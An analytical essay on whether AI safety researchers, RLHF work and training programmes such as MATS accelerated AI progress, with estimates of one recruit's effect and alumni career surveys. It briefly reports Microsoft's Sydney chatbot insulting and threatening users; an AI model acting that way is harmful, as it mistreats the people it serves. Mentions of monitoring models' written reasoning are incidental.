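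Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that no other method could yet produce a chatbot fit to sell. Others blamed careless training, since Sydney also repeated itself in ways that better supervised models did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft trained it.

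All this suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT noticeably more pleasant to use and much less likely to embarrass OpenAI. Christiano gives more weight to its being free for anyone to use in a simple chat window. The two explanations are compatible, because a company is more willing to offer everyone a chatbot that seldom gives outrageous answers.

### Ngo's charge

In *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, Ngo argues that the ChatGPT case was part of a pattern. He says alignment researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push toward AGI "under the banner of safety", and he includes himself among those who failed to object. At all three companies, people known as alignment researchers scaled up language models and then added human feedback.

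Irving was largely responsible for this at DeepMind. After starting Gopher, the company's first large language model, he led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Its paper presented Sparrow as a step in alignment, but Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main model. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

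Ngo objects that people who meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, found a justification for each step, and almost never criticised one another in public. He thinks people with such a record should not have great power, nor should a community that doesn't hold them to account. He does not say that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to predict consequences on that scale.

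Some of Ngo's evidence for insincerity is stronger than the rest. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which plainly contradicted this argument because the factories would add to that computing power. Ngo also finds it suspicious that researchers at DeepMind called language models safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning, and then applied reinforcement learning to language models. But someone could reasonably fear an AI that learns everything from rewards and still accept a small amount of such training at the end.

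Ngo retracted one accusation, that Amodei would not hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Commenters had replied that OpenAI kept the results private for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the work. He still thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

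### Christiano's defence

Christiano wrote his defence two months after ChatGPT's release, three and a half years before Ngo's post. He argues that researchers can rarely solve the harder problems of alignment before they have tried the basic solutions. Nobody could study how RLHF fails until someone had built it, and warnings about its subtler failures would have persuaded few people who had never seen it work. A safety field that avoided everything useful would also have no engineering experience when it needed to put its ideas into practice.

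He doubts that avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI much, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback once it became important enough to their products. He compares slowing AI by leaving it unhelpful to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes will be more painful and the public will turn against them. But he also denies that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

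In a footnote added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimates the effect at a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, which fits his estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Habryka's estimate was far higher. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of this. He put total investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so this would be a 2% to 5% increase. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, but calculated that it would bring AGI only a week or two closer, or less than a week if it lasted a single year. He guessed that the whole ChatGPT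 release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought more of the money would go directly toward AGI and saw some chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would matter enormously.

Neither estimate rests on much data, and both come from early 2023, before the size of the boom was clear. Ngo cites a calculation that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth of the American economy in the first nine months of 2025. Nobody knows how much of that is due to ChatGPT, but if even a small part is, $10 billion was too low. Ngo also complains that the original version of Christiano's post did not mention ChatGPT, and that Christiano ignored OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which came from research he had started.

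### Does going faster now mean going slower later?

Christiano's other main argument is about overhangs. If developers had avoided RLHF, he says, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Similarly, he would much rather the first AI that transforms the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A developer that has spent only $1 billion can still multiply its budget by ten, which might produce a sudden leap.

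This matters to him because he expects most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous and researchers can observe the failures they worry about. He therefore wants that final period to last as long as possible, even if it begins sooner. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

Ngo starts from a simpler view, that progress takes time and earlier work lets people do more later. He adds that Christiano himself expects AI to contribute increasingly to its own development, so early advances should compound. A shortage could still limit the pace, and a shortage of chips seemed the most plausible. That limit now looks less firm, since the capital spending of five technology companies exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

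Ngo also points out that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress explodes without new chips. If they are right, using up spare hardware early has not protected anyone, and the work that people defended on those grounds brought the explosion closer.

One commenter thought Ngo had missed the argument's point. Everyone agrees that faster work now brings AGI sooner, the commenter said, but the claim is that progress at any given level of capability will be slower, because the world will have fewer chips when AI gets there. That would apply to a software-only singularity too, since the AI systems doing the research would have less hardware to run on. But the commenter admitted that impressive demonstrations attract money for hardware, which could undo the effect. Another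 replied that the timing now looks about as bad as it could be, because AI seems likely to start improving itself just as spending on hardware rises most steeply.

The argument therefore depends on how ChatGPT changed the number of chips available at each level of capability. ChatGPT lowered that number by bringing capabilities forward, but also raised it by attracting investment. The second effect may well have been larger, given how much companies have spent on data centers since 2022. If so, ChatGPT made AI arrive sooner without slowing the final stage of progress.

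### Replies to Ngo

Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei do not appear to have replied under *What just happened?*, but Christiano privately corrected one point, telling Ngo that he had not supported the aggressive scaling of GPT-2. A book by Sebastian Mallaby lists him among those who favored it.

The most detailed reply from inside a company came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight. Marks says he would have made the same choices as Christiano and ought to change course if those choices made things worse, but he isn't convinced they did. He thinks progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems, so showing that alignment work made AI more profitable is not enough to condemn it.

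Marks adds that the present situation could be much worse. Today's models mostly don't cause havoc, though they could cause a lot of it. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it, and they can help with research whose results no program can score. He partly credits the decision to build AI from language models for this.

Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of this to luck. He compares alignment researchers at AI companies to people who foresee the First World War, fail to prevent it and go to work on more accurate weapons to spare civilians. Each may do some good, but together they contribute to the war. When Ngo first brought up the war, Marks had replied that the comparison counts mainly against people who want their preferred company to win. Marks says this is not his main aim and doubts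 that the comparison is apt.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, argued that the historical record may make the AI safety community look more harmful than it was. In 2023 his group left some promising ideas about capabilities unpublished. It got almost no credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and finding money. By contrast, people who join a frontier company become well known even if they later leave in protest. A history of the field will therefore include many safety researchers who sped up AI and few who chose not to.

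### What would have happened without them?

Most of the ingredients of ChatGPT did not depend on the safety community, and some company would eventually have released a popular chatbot. As Christiano noted under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, language researchers at Google invented the transformer, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training a transformer to predict text had nothing to do with alignment. Computing power would have kept getting cheaper. By early 2022 Google had also trained a conversational model, LaMDA, without RLHF. The start-up Character.AI impressed many users with chatbots that seem to have relied mainly on prompts and supervised training.

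But it might have taken much longer. Habryka observed that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF system, and its staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind had Sparrow, but that was Irving's project. Christiano thinks Schulman would have built something equally good anyway, since he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so he is a poor example of what outsiders would have done.

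This weakens the common defence that someone else would have done the work anyway. If two researchers can each make the same advance, and each goes ahead because the other would, neither makes a difference alone. But if both held back, the advance would have to wait for a third person, perhaps for years. Ngo says the likely "someone else" for ChatGPT was another group of researchers nominally motivated by alignment. Christiano may therefore be right that he personally sped up AI by only a few days, even if all such researchers together had a much larger effect.

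Anthropic's restraint achieved little. Amodei says the company held Claude back for fear of starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began. One commenter on *What just happened?* wonders whether holding back was a good decision, since releasing Claude first might have given a more cautious company the public's attention and the political influence that came with it.

Estimates of how much the community sped up AI in total are little better than guesses. One commenter who defended the field put the upper limit at 24 to 48 months. The most plausible figure seems to be well below that but far above a few days, given that DeepMind paid fairly little attention to language models before Irving arrived, and that Amodei drove their scaling at OpenAI. If so, most of the effect came from founding companies and scaling up models, and a smaller part from RLHF. The benefits are just as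 uncertain. Without these people, AI might have come later, but from companies whose leaders had never thought about losing control of it.

In 2015 the safety community made up a large share of the few people who believed that AGI was near enough to work on, so its members could found a company or redirect one. Thousands of engineers and most large technology companies now believe the same, so a newcomer who joins one of these companies is much less likely to change what it does.

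## How much difference does one more researcher make?

A newcomer adds to a company's labor even without changing how the company behaves. A simple way to estimate the effect on the pace of AI is to compare one person with the number already doing the work. For that number, Expert 8, one of the anonymous advisers whose answers 80,000 Hours published, used the roughly 6,000 authors at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One more researcher is an increase of 1/6,000, or about 0.017%. If AI progress grew in step with the number of researchers, and AGI was otherwise ten years away, this person would bring it about 15 hours closer.

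### From one in 6,000 to four hours

Progress probably grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because they duplicate some of one another's work and share a limited supply of computing power. In a LessWrong discussion about the side effects of safety research, a participant who appears to be Christiano guessed that 10% more people doing capabilities work would speed up progress by perhaps 3%. At that rate, 1% more people means about 0.3% more progress. The general formula is

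time saved = *T* × *e* / *N*

where *T* is the time left until AGI, *N* is the number of researchers, and *e* is the percentage gain in progress from 1% more of them. With *e* at 0.3 and *N* at 6,000, one person speeds up progress by 0.005%. Ten years contain about 87,660 hours, so this saves a little over four hours.

None of the three inputs is well known. Ten years is a round number, and it looks long after the advances of 2026. With three years left, the same person saves about 80 minutes. Expert 8's 6,000 authors included many academics whose work will never affect a frontier model. If only 1,000 people work on the real bottlenecks, adding one more brings AGI about 26 hours closer. But the field has grown since 2021, and four AI companies alone now employ more than 11,000 people, though not all of them do research.

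Safety researchers speed up AI too, but probably by less. The same LessWrong participant guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover into capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, because they aren't trying to speed it up. In a field of 6,000, each safety researcher would then bring progress forward by at most an hour and a half over ten years. Someone objected that safety researchers have had some of the most valuable ideas, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reply was that clever ideas matter much less than spending more money on bigger models, and that safety-minded people sped up AI mainly when they deliberately scaled up models, as with GPT-3. This fits OpenAI's history fairly well, but it also means that the guess of less than 1% leaves out deliberate scaling, the community's biggest effect on AI progress.

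Expert 8 thinks the benefits of having safety-minded people throughout machine learning easily outweigh an effect this small, but does not extend the argument to large companies and funders, whose decisions can affect many researchers at once. Field-building organisations expect fellowships to train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. If, for illustration, one in ten of them went into capabilities work, those 200 people would speed up progress by about 1%, or five weeks over ten years. The other 1,800 would more than double the safety field, so a funder might still accept the trade, but five weeks is enough to take into account.

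### If a few people do most of the work

An average is misleading if, as Expert 9 believes, a few people account for most of the progress. Suppose the top 1% of researchers, 60 people out of 6,000, produce half of all progress. The same formula then gives very different results for those 60 people and for everyone else.

| Researcher | Share of all progress | Brings AGI closer by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 6,000 | 0.017% | 4.4 hours |
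| One of the top 60 | 0.83% | 9 days |
| One of the other 5,940 | 0.008% | 2.2 hours |

Nine days may be too low for the top group. The factor of 0.3 allows for duplicated work, and others are presumably least likely to duplicate the work of the best researchers. Without that factor, each of them saves about a month. Christiano's estimate that his work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent is close to the 0.25% used to get nine days, but this is a weak check because both numbers come from guesses, apparently by the same person.

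An adviser who knows nothing about a student should still expect an effect of about four hours, because that average already includes the small chance of nine days. The uneven distribution matters when someone can pick out talented people, as a fellowship nearly as hard to get into as Harvard tries to do. If its selection raises the chance that a trainee ends up in the top group from 1% to 10%, the expected effect of a trainee who goes into capabilities rises from four hours to about a day. Selection should also raise what trainees contribute if they stay in safety, so where they go afterwards matters more for more selective programmes.

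Expert 11 considers an extreme case, a "stroke of genius" that brings AGI six months closer. Six months is about a thousand times as long as four hours, so if one recruit in a thousand had such an insight and shared it, the expected effect of a recruit would double. Expert 11 notes that the researcher could choose not to tell the employer. That would take a lot of self-control, since the insight would probably make the researcher's career.

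### What a few hours cost safety research

The time a new capabilities researcher takes away from safety work can be compared with the time the same person could have spent on it. If AGI is ten years away and the recruit shortens that by 0.005%, it arrives about four hours sooner. A full-time researcher works about 20,000 hours in ten years, so each safety researcher loses one working hour. With 1,000 people in the field, the total loss is 1,000 hours. The recruit would have added 20,000 hours by going into safety instead.

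Measured this way, a training programme does more good than harm unless more than about 95% of its trainees go into capabilities. But if one of the 60 most talented researchers went into capabilities, the safety field would lose about 50,000 hours, which is more than an ordinary safety researcher works in two decades.

People who think faster AI does damage beyond the lost working hours will want to give acceleration more weight. The LessWrong participant suggested judging a project by its safety progress minus *X* times its acceleration of AI, where *X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. By this measure, a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration is better than a cautious one that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration whenever *X* is below 9. Someone who looked only at the ratio of safety to acceleration would always choose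 the cautious project, however little it achieved. Expert 1 leans toward letting junior people learn at AI companies but might change this advice if a month of faster capabilities did much more harm than a month of faster alignment research did good, which amounts to a high *X*.

### Serial time

The comparison of hours also assumes that 20,000 extra hours are useful whenever people put them in. Expert 3 disputes this for research that needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra people can't replace. In Expert 3's example, a problem takes 20 years without an AGI to study or 10 years with one, and only 5 years remain once AGI exists.

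If researchers work for *a* years before AGI and *b* years after it, they complete *a*/20 + *b*/10 of the problem. For each year sooner that AGI comes, they complete a twentieth less of the problem beforehand and need an extra half-year after AGI to make that up. Christiano hopes that using up spare hardware early would slow the last stage of progress. In this example, that would make up for the lost time only if the last stage grew by at least six months for every year lost beforehand. If AGI cut the remaining work to four years instead of ten, the five years after its arrival would be enough and nobody would have to start early. Expert 3 grants that some alignment work will become much easier with AGI, but expects predictable hurdles to remain.

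Serial time also reduces the value of a safety recruit. Suppose a problem requires ten two-year experiments, and researchers can design each one only after seeing the results of the last. A thousand more people would not solve it any sooner, but each new capabilities researcher would still take away four hours. The safety recruit's 20,000 hours would then be worth nothing, and the comparison would reverse. Few problems are likely to be this rigid, because more people can try several first steps at once, and one of them may find a shortcut.

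Nobody knows how much of alignment is serial, and Expert 3 says few people can tell where the serial bottlenecks are. Expert 3's rule of thumb is to avoid advancing capabilities, or to do it in private if necessary. That is reasonable, but a stronger argument against capabilities work than against training people. Four hours are only about 1/40,000 of a twenty-year problem, and researchers who don't know which problems are serial have good reason to start on many of them soon.

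### Gains inside a company and losses outside

Another way to estimate one person's effect is by how much they change the chance of a good outcome. In a LessWrong debate about whether engineers should join frontier companies, one commenter supposed that the companies had a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and thought that someone who joined and raised this to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. Another replied that researchers at non-profits might have an 80% chance if they had enough time, and that joining a company could take some of that time away. By this reply, a gain of 0.01 percentage points inside the companies does net harm if it lowers the non-profits' chance by more than 0.0025 points.

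The figure follows if the two groups succeed or fail independently and the world needs only one of them to succeed. Call the companies' chance *p* and the outsiders' chance *q*. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

which is 84% here. A better chance inside the companies only helps when the outsiders fail, which happens 20% of the time, so 0.01 points are worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points overall. A worse chance outside only hurts when the companies fail, which happens 80% of the time, so 0.0025 points cost 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002. In general, a gain inside breaks even when the loss outside equals

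gain × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

The answer depends heavily on which group someone trusts more.

| Companies' chance | Outsiders' chance | Loss outside that cancels a 0.01-point gain inside |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.0025 points |
| 5% | 80% | 0.0021 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0.01 points |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0119 points |
| 50% | 10% | 0.018 points |

The commenter who favored joining rejected the reply's numbers as unrealistic, and the two eventually found that much of their disagreement was about whether successful alignment would look like ordinary machine learning. If it does, the companies are well placed to do it. The 80% figure also depended on outsiders having enough time, which is in doubt.

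The assumption that either group can succeed alone is also doubtful. An outsider's method protects people only if the companies building AGI use it, and another participant argued that those companies need alignment researchers on staff to use it. If success requires outsiders to find a method and companies to apply it, the overall chance is *p* × *q*, or 16%. The loss that cancels a 0.01-point gain is then 0.01 × *q*/*p*, or 0.04 points, sixteen times as much as before. The same probabilities can therefore support opposite advice, depending on whether the two groups compete or depend on each other.

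To combine the rule with the estimate in hours, suppose each extra year raises the outsiders' chance by five points. Four hours would then add about 0.0025 points, so under the original assumptions an average capabilities researcher breaks even by raising the company's chance by 0.01 points. Someone who scales up models has no obvious way to do that. An alignment researcher at the company causes less than half as much spillover and works on the problem directly, so the job could be worthwhile even for someone who trusts outsiders far more. One of the top 60 capabilities researchers would have to raise the company's chance by half a point, which is a lot for one person.

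### Would someone else take the job?

All these estimates assume that a recruit adds one person to the field. But if a company has a fixed number of posts, it would otherwise have hired the runner-up, and the recruit's effect is only the difference between their contributions. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much, an average recruit brings AGI closer by about 26 minutes instead of four hours.

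But the runner-up may join a rival and displace someone there, who then applies somewhere else. The chain ends when someone leaves AI or when a company creates a post it would not otherwise have had. In the second case, the field grows by one. This happens most often when companies are short of good people rather than money for salaries, and the high pay at frontier companies suggests that they are, at least for the best candidates.

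Replaceability applies to good work as well as harmful work. If a company would fill an alignment post anyway, as Halberstadt argues, then taking it does little harm but also little good, unless the recruit is better than the runner-up. People who join for safety reasons often say that they care more about the risks than a typical engineer of the same ability. A critic in the LessWrong debate accepted that this may be true but asked how they would act on that concern when the company decides what they work on. The critic also pointed out that someone who takes a capabilities job on the grounds that another person would otherwise do it has to hope not to be too good at it.

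The number of people who get the same advice matters too. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one post. If one withdraws, the company can still hire someone just as good, but if all ten withdraw, it has to hire someone weaker or leave the post empty. An adviser answering one student can reasonably consider only the effect of that student's choice. A careers organisation whose website reaches thousands should consider what happens if most of them follow its advice. The same reasoning explains why "someone else would have done it" was a poor excuse when the other person was also a safety researcher.

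Recruits can also influence companies through their choice of employer, which a count of researchers leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The approach only works for candidates with several offers, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that hiring for Anthropic improves its rivals. But he also admits that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead and that being ahead speeds up the field.

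Expert 11 tries to quantify a different kind of influence, on trust between companies. Expert 11 thinks a capabilities job at a large company is probably worth taking if the employee can honestly lower by 1% the probability that one company assigns to being betrayed by another. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. Nobody can measure such changes, so the figures mainly show how much benefit Expert 11 would want in return for the capabilities work. Expert 11 advises people who doubt their ability to judge social situations to stay out of capabilities research altogether.

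### When AI does part of the research

Counting people becomes less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

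The reported increases for code are larger. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a securities filing that October, it said daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Research output grows more slowly than the amount of code. In one model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps them with nothing else, and the new code is as useful as the old. Under these assumptions, a researcher's output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code means 2.8 times the output. Forty-five times the code would mean 6.7 times the output, but that figure is hard to trust because AI often writes longer programs than people do, and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand.

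Research also needs computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In the model, if researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same computing power, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.8. A 10% increase in labor gives 5.4% more progress, compared with 3% in the LessWrong guess, which would raise the estimate for one recruit from four hours to eight. The two figures may still be compatible, because speeding up every researcher by 10% probably achieves more than hiring 10% more people, who have to coordinate and sometimes repeat one another's work.

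By Tadepalli's account, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy them more computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

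For a new recruit, the effect depends on how AI is used. If AI replaces human labor and does a quarter of the work, each person's share shrinks by a quarter, and the four hours a recruit saves become about three. If AI makes everyone twice as productive, each person's share stays the same. But if the pace of progress also doubles, the ten years until AGI become five, and the same share saves about two hours, though each of those hours now contains twice as much progress. If computing power is the main limit, another person who can write code adds little, while someone who is unusually good at choosing experiments may add a lot. The gap between the top 60 and everyone else would then grow.

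*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to the idea that good researchers still matter. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power in training than outsiders had assumed. But he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for the research itself, so a recruit's ideas are worth most at a company with enough computing power to test them.

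A company's decisions can matter far more than one person's labor, though some decisions that look large do not. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. Over ten years, a dozen average capabilities researchers would together bring dangerous capabilities forward by roughly the same two to three days.

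Restricting the use of new models in research would delay automation more than withholding one researcher's labor. If Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model to improve the next, and kept this up while AI was taking over the research, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first would come about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that someone who helps bring about such a rule could have hundreds of times the effect of someone who adds or withholds ordinary research labor.

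Limits on AI development could make its pace depend more on safety researchers than on capabilities researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures like this, although he sees drawbacks in the one Pachocki suggested, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If companies kept to such limits, hiring more capabilities researchers would only bring them to the next limit sooner, and they would then have to wait for safety research to advance enough for them to continue.

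## Where do people go after safety training, and what can programmes do about it?

A training programme can estimate its effect on the pace of AI only if it knows how many of its trainees go into capabilities work. Few programmes have published figures, and most of the published figures are about the MATS fellowship.

### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it isn't aligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

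MATS first published a figure of 7%, then removed two people who had not finished the programme in the period it was studying. Three alumni who had finished chose capabilities, but two of them answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because several other alumni also answered late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third described working on start-ups that boost AI safety, which does not sound much like capabilities work.

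The bigger uncertainty is about the 54% who did not answer. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and about 85 stayed silent. If a share *s* of the silent alumni worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni was

0.46 × 1.4% + 0.54 × *s*

| Share of silent alumni in capabilities | Share of all alumni in capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
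| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 55% |

People who have left safety have less reason to answer a survey from a safety programme, so the true share working on capabilities was probably above 1.4%. But for it to reach 11%, alumni who didn't respond would have had to go into capabilities at 14 times the rate of those who did. By the same method, the share working on alignment was between 36% and 90%. Even if 55% had gone into capabilities, which looks impossible, that would be well below the 95% at which a programme would start to do net harm, on a simple comparison of working hours.

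### Public profiles and newer surveys

Public profiles often cover people who don't answer surveys. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people for AI governance. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, used personal judgment to decide who worked in safety, and warned that the results were only roughly right. When asked how many people had gone to frontier companies, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30, excluding those explicitly on safety teams.

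This figure could overstate or understate capabilities work. Some of the 30 may work in policy or security, and the figure leaves out anyone who builds AI at a start-up. Several of the nine fellowships also train policy researchers or journalists, who seldom end up training models. If all 30 came from MATS, Apart and PIBBSS, which mostly train technical researchers, they would make up 10% of the 301 people from those programmes.

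In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter who evidently works at MATS wrote that its career records show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. By that ratio, capabilities roles make up about 11% of the two groups combined, compared with 1.4% in the 2024 survey. The commenter did not explain how MATS had classified the jobs, so the difference may come from newer cohorts, more complete records or a broader definition of capabilities work.

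In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 responses, 106 of which it broke down by cohort. Of these 106 people, about 95% reported working at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier company. At least 81 of them must therefore be counted in both groups, and the breakdown doesn't separate safety jobs from others. All 18 respondents from the latest cohort are counted as working at frontier companies, which is hard to believe given how few fellows had found jobs there a year earlier. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its success because its keenest alumni were the most likely to answer.

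MATS now tells applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another call for applicants, MATS applies this figure to people who graduated before 2025, which leaves out more recent graduates, who may still be looking for work. It doesn't report what the other 20% do.

MATS ran a four-month extension of its programme that ended in July 2024. In a small follow-up about five months later, 18 of the 36 participants answered. Eleven worked full time on safety, four did some safety-related work and three had no job. Many had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a frontier company, in a technical job outside safety.

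Eighteen people are too few for reliable percentages, but their difficulties suggest how safety training can lead to capabilities work without anyone changing their mind. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person recalled hearing MATS participants say, perhaps as a joke, that they would have to work in capabilities if they couldn't get a safety job. Another person knew recent graduates who were applying for both kinds of job.

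### What the figures leave out

Nobody knows what these people would have done without the training. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical one was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS reports that when it asked one cohort what they might have done instead of the programme, 41% chose working at a technology company, 46% studying on their own and 50% doing independent research. Participants could choose more than one answer, and the question was only about that summer.

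If a tenth of a programme's alumni work on capabilities but a fifth would have done so otherwise, the programme has reduced the number of people working on capabilities. If nearly all the alumni would otherwise have stayed in another field, such as physics, it has increased that number. One respondent to the 2024 survey probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this change was for the better.

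The surveys also cover only the first few years of a career. The earliest alumni in the 2024 survey had left the programme only about two years earlier. A similar survey in OpenAI's early days would have counted Dario Amodei as a safety researcher, because he ran the safety team. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that field-building produced one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. Another expected a worse ratio, but noted that data are hard to collect because most effects of a student group take several years to appear.

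Surveys also classify jobs by their stated purpose. MATS counts people on the safety teams of frontier companies as working on alignment, though some of their work may speed up AI. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said that "all safety work is capabilities work" in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He compared safety research to work on a plane's steering, since passengers who trust the plane to land where they want will also want a faster engine. Kidd thinks only a sealed laboratory with completely loyal staff and enormous resources could avoid this. If he is right, a programme would need to know what its alumni do at work, as well as which team they belong to.

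### Mechanize and the charge of betrayed trust

The best-known recent case of people leaving a safety-funded organisation to speed up AI did not involve trainees. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that studies and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, where Besiroglu had been associate director from the start. Mechanize is a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise ordinary jobs, and aims for "the full automation of the economy".

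One critic on LessWrong called this "a massive burning of the commons". A forecasting group does better work if it hires people who disagree with one another and if outsiders talk to it openly. The critic argued that both depend on trust that the staff won't use what they learn to profit from faster AI. After Mechanize, people might tell such groups less, and donors worried about extinction might hesitate to fund them.

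Another commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change as much as Epoch's should offer to return unspent donations. Epoch had appealed for donations in early 2023 to cover its work until September 2025, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, said after the launch of Mechanize that he had become more sceptical of AI risk over the years. But donors who wanted good forecasts had probably received them, and Sevilla pointed out that people who fear AI far more than he does rely heavily on Epoch's work.

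Defenders replied that the founders had hidden nothing. Barnett had argued publicly against the usual case for AI risk for years, and in a recorded debate he and Erdil came close to laughing at it. Anyone who took them for allies, including a funder, could have checked. One defender, who disclosed an investment in Mechanize, said the founders had engaged with the arguments about risk more than most people had. This defence answers the accusation of dishonesty well, but it doesn't show that Mechanize is harmless. It also suggests that funders should have looked more closely.

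Another reply, from an Epoch employee, was that hiring only people who share the community's fears is "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The community would then get its forecasts from its own advocates and have little reason to trust them. The critic accepted that screening has drawbacks, but answered that people can listen to a good forecaster without paying for the forecaster's work. Doctors and lawyers already accept limits on how they use what they learn at work.

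Another commenter objected that those limits protect particular secrets, such as a patient's diagnosis. A general rule against using knowledge in ways that former colleagues dislike would also have silenced the employees who left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety. When the commenter asked what the founders had misused, the critic named no confidential information and said they were recklessly speeding up AI. So the complaint about trust depends largely on whether Mechanize is harmful, which the two sides already disputed.

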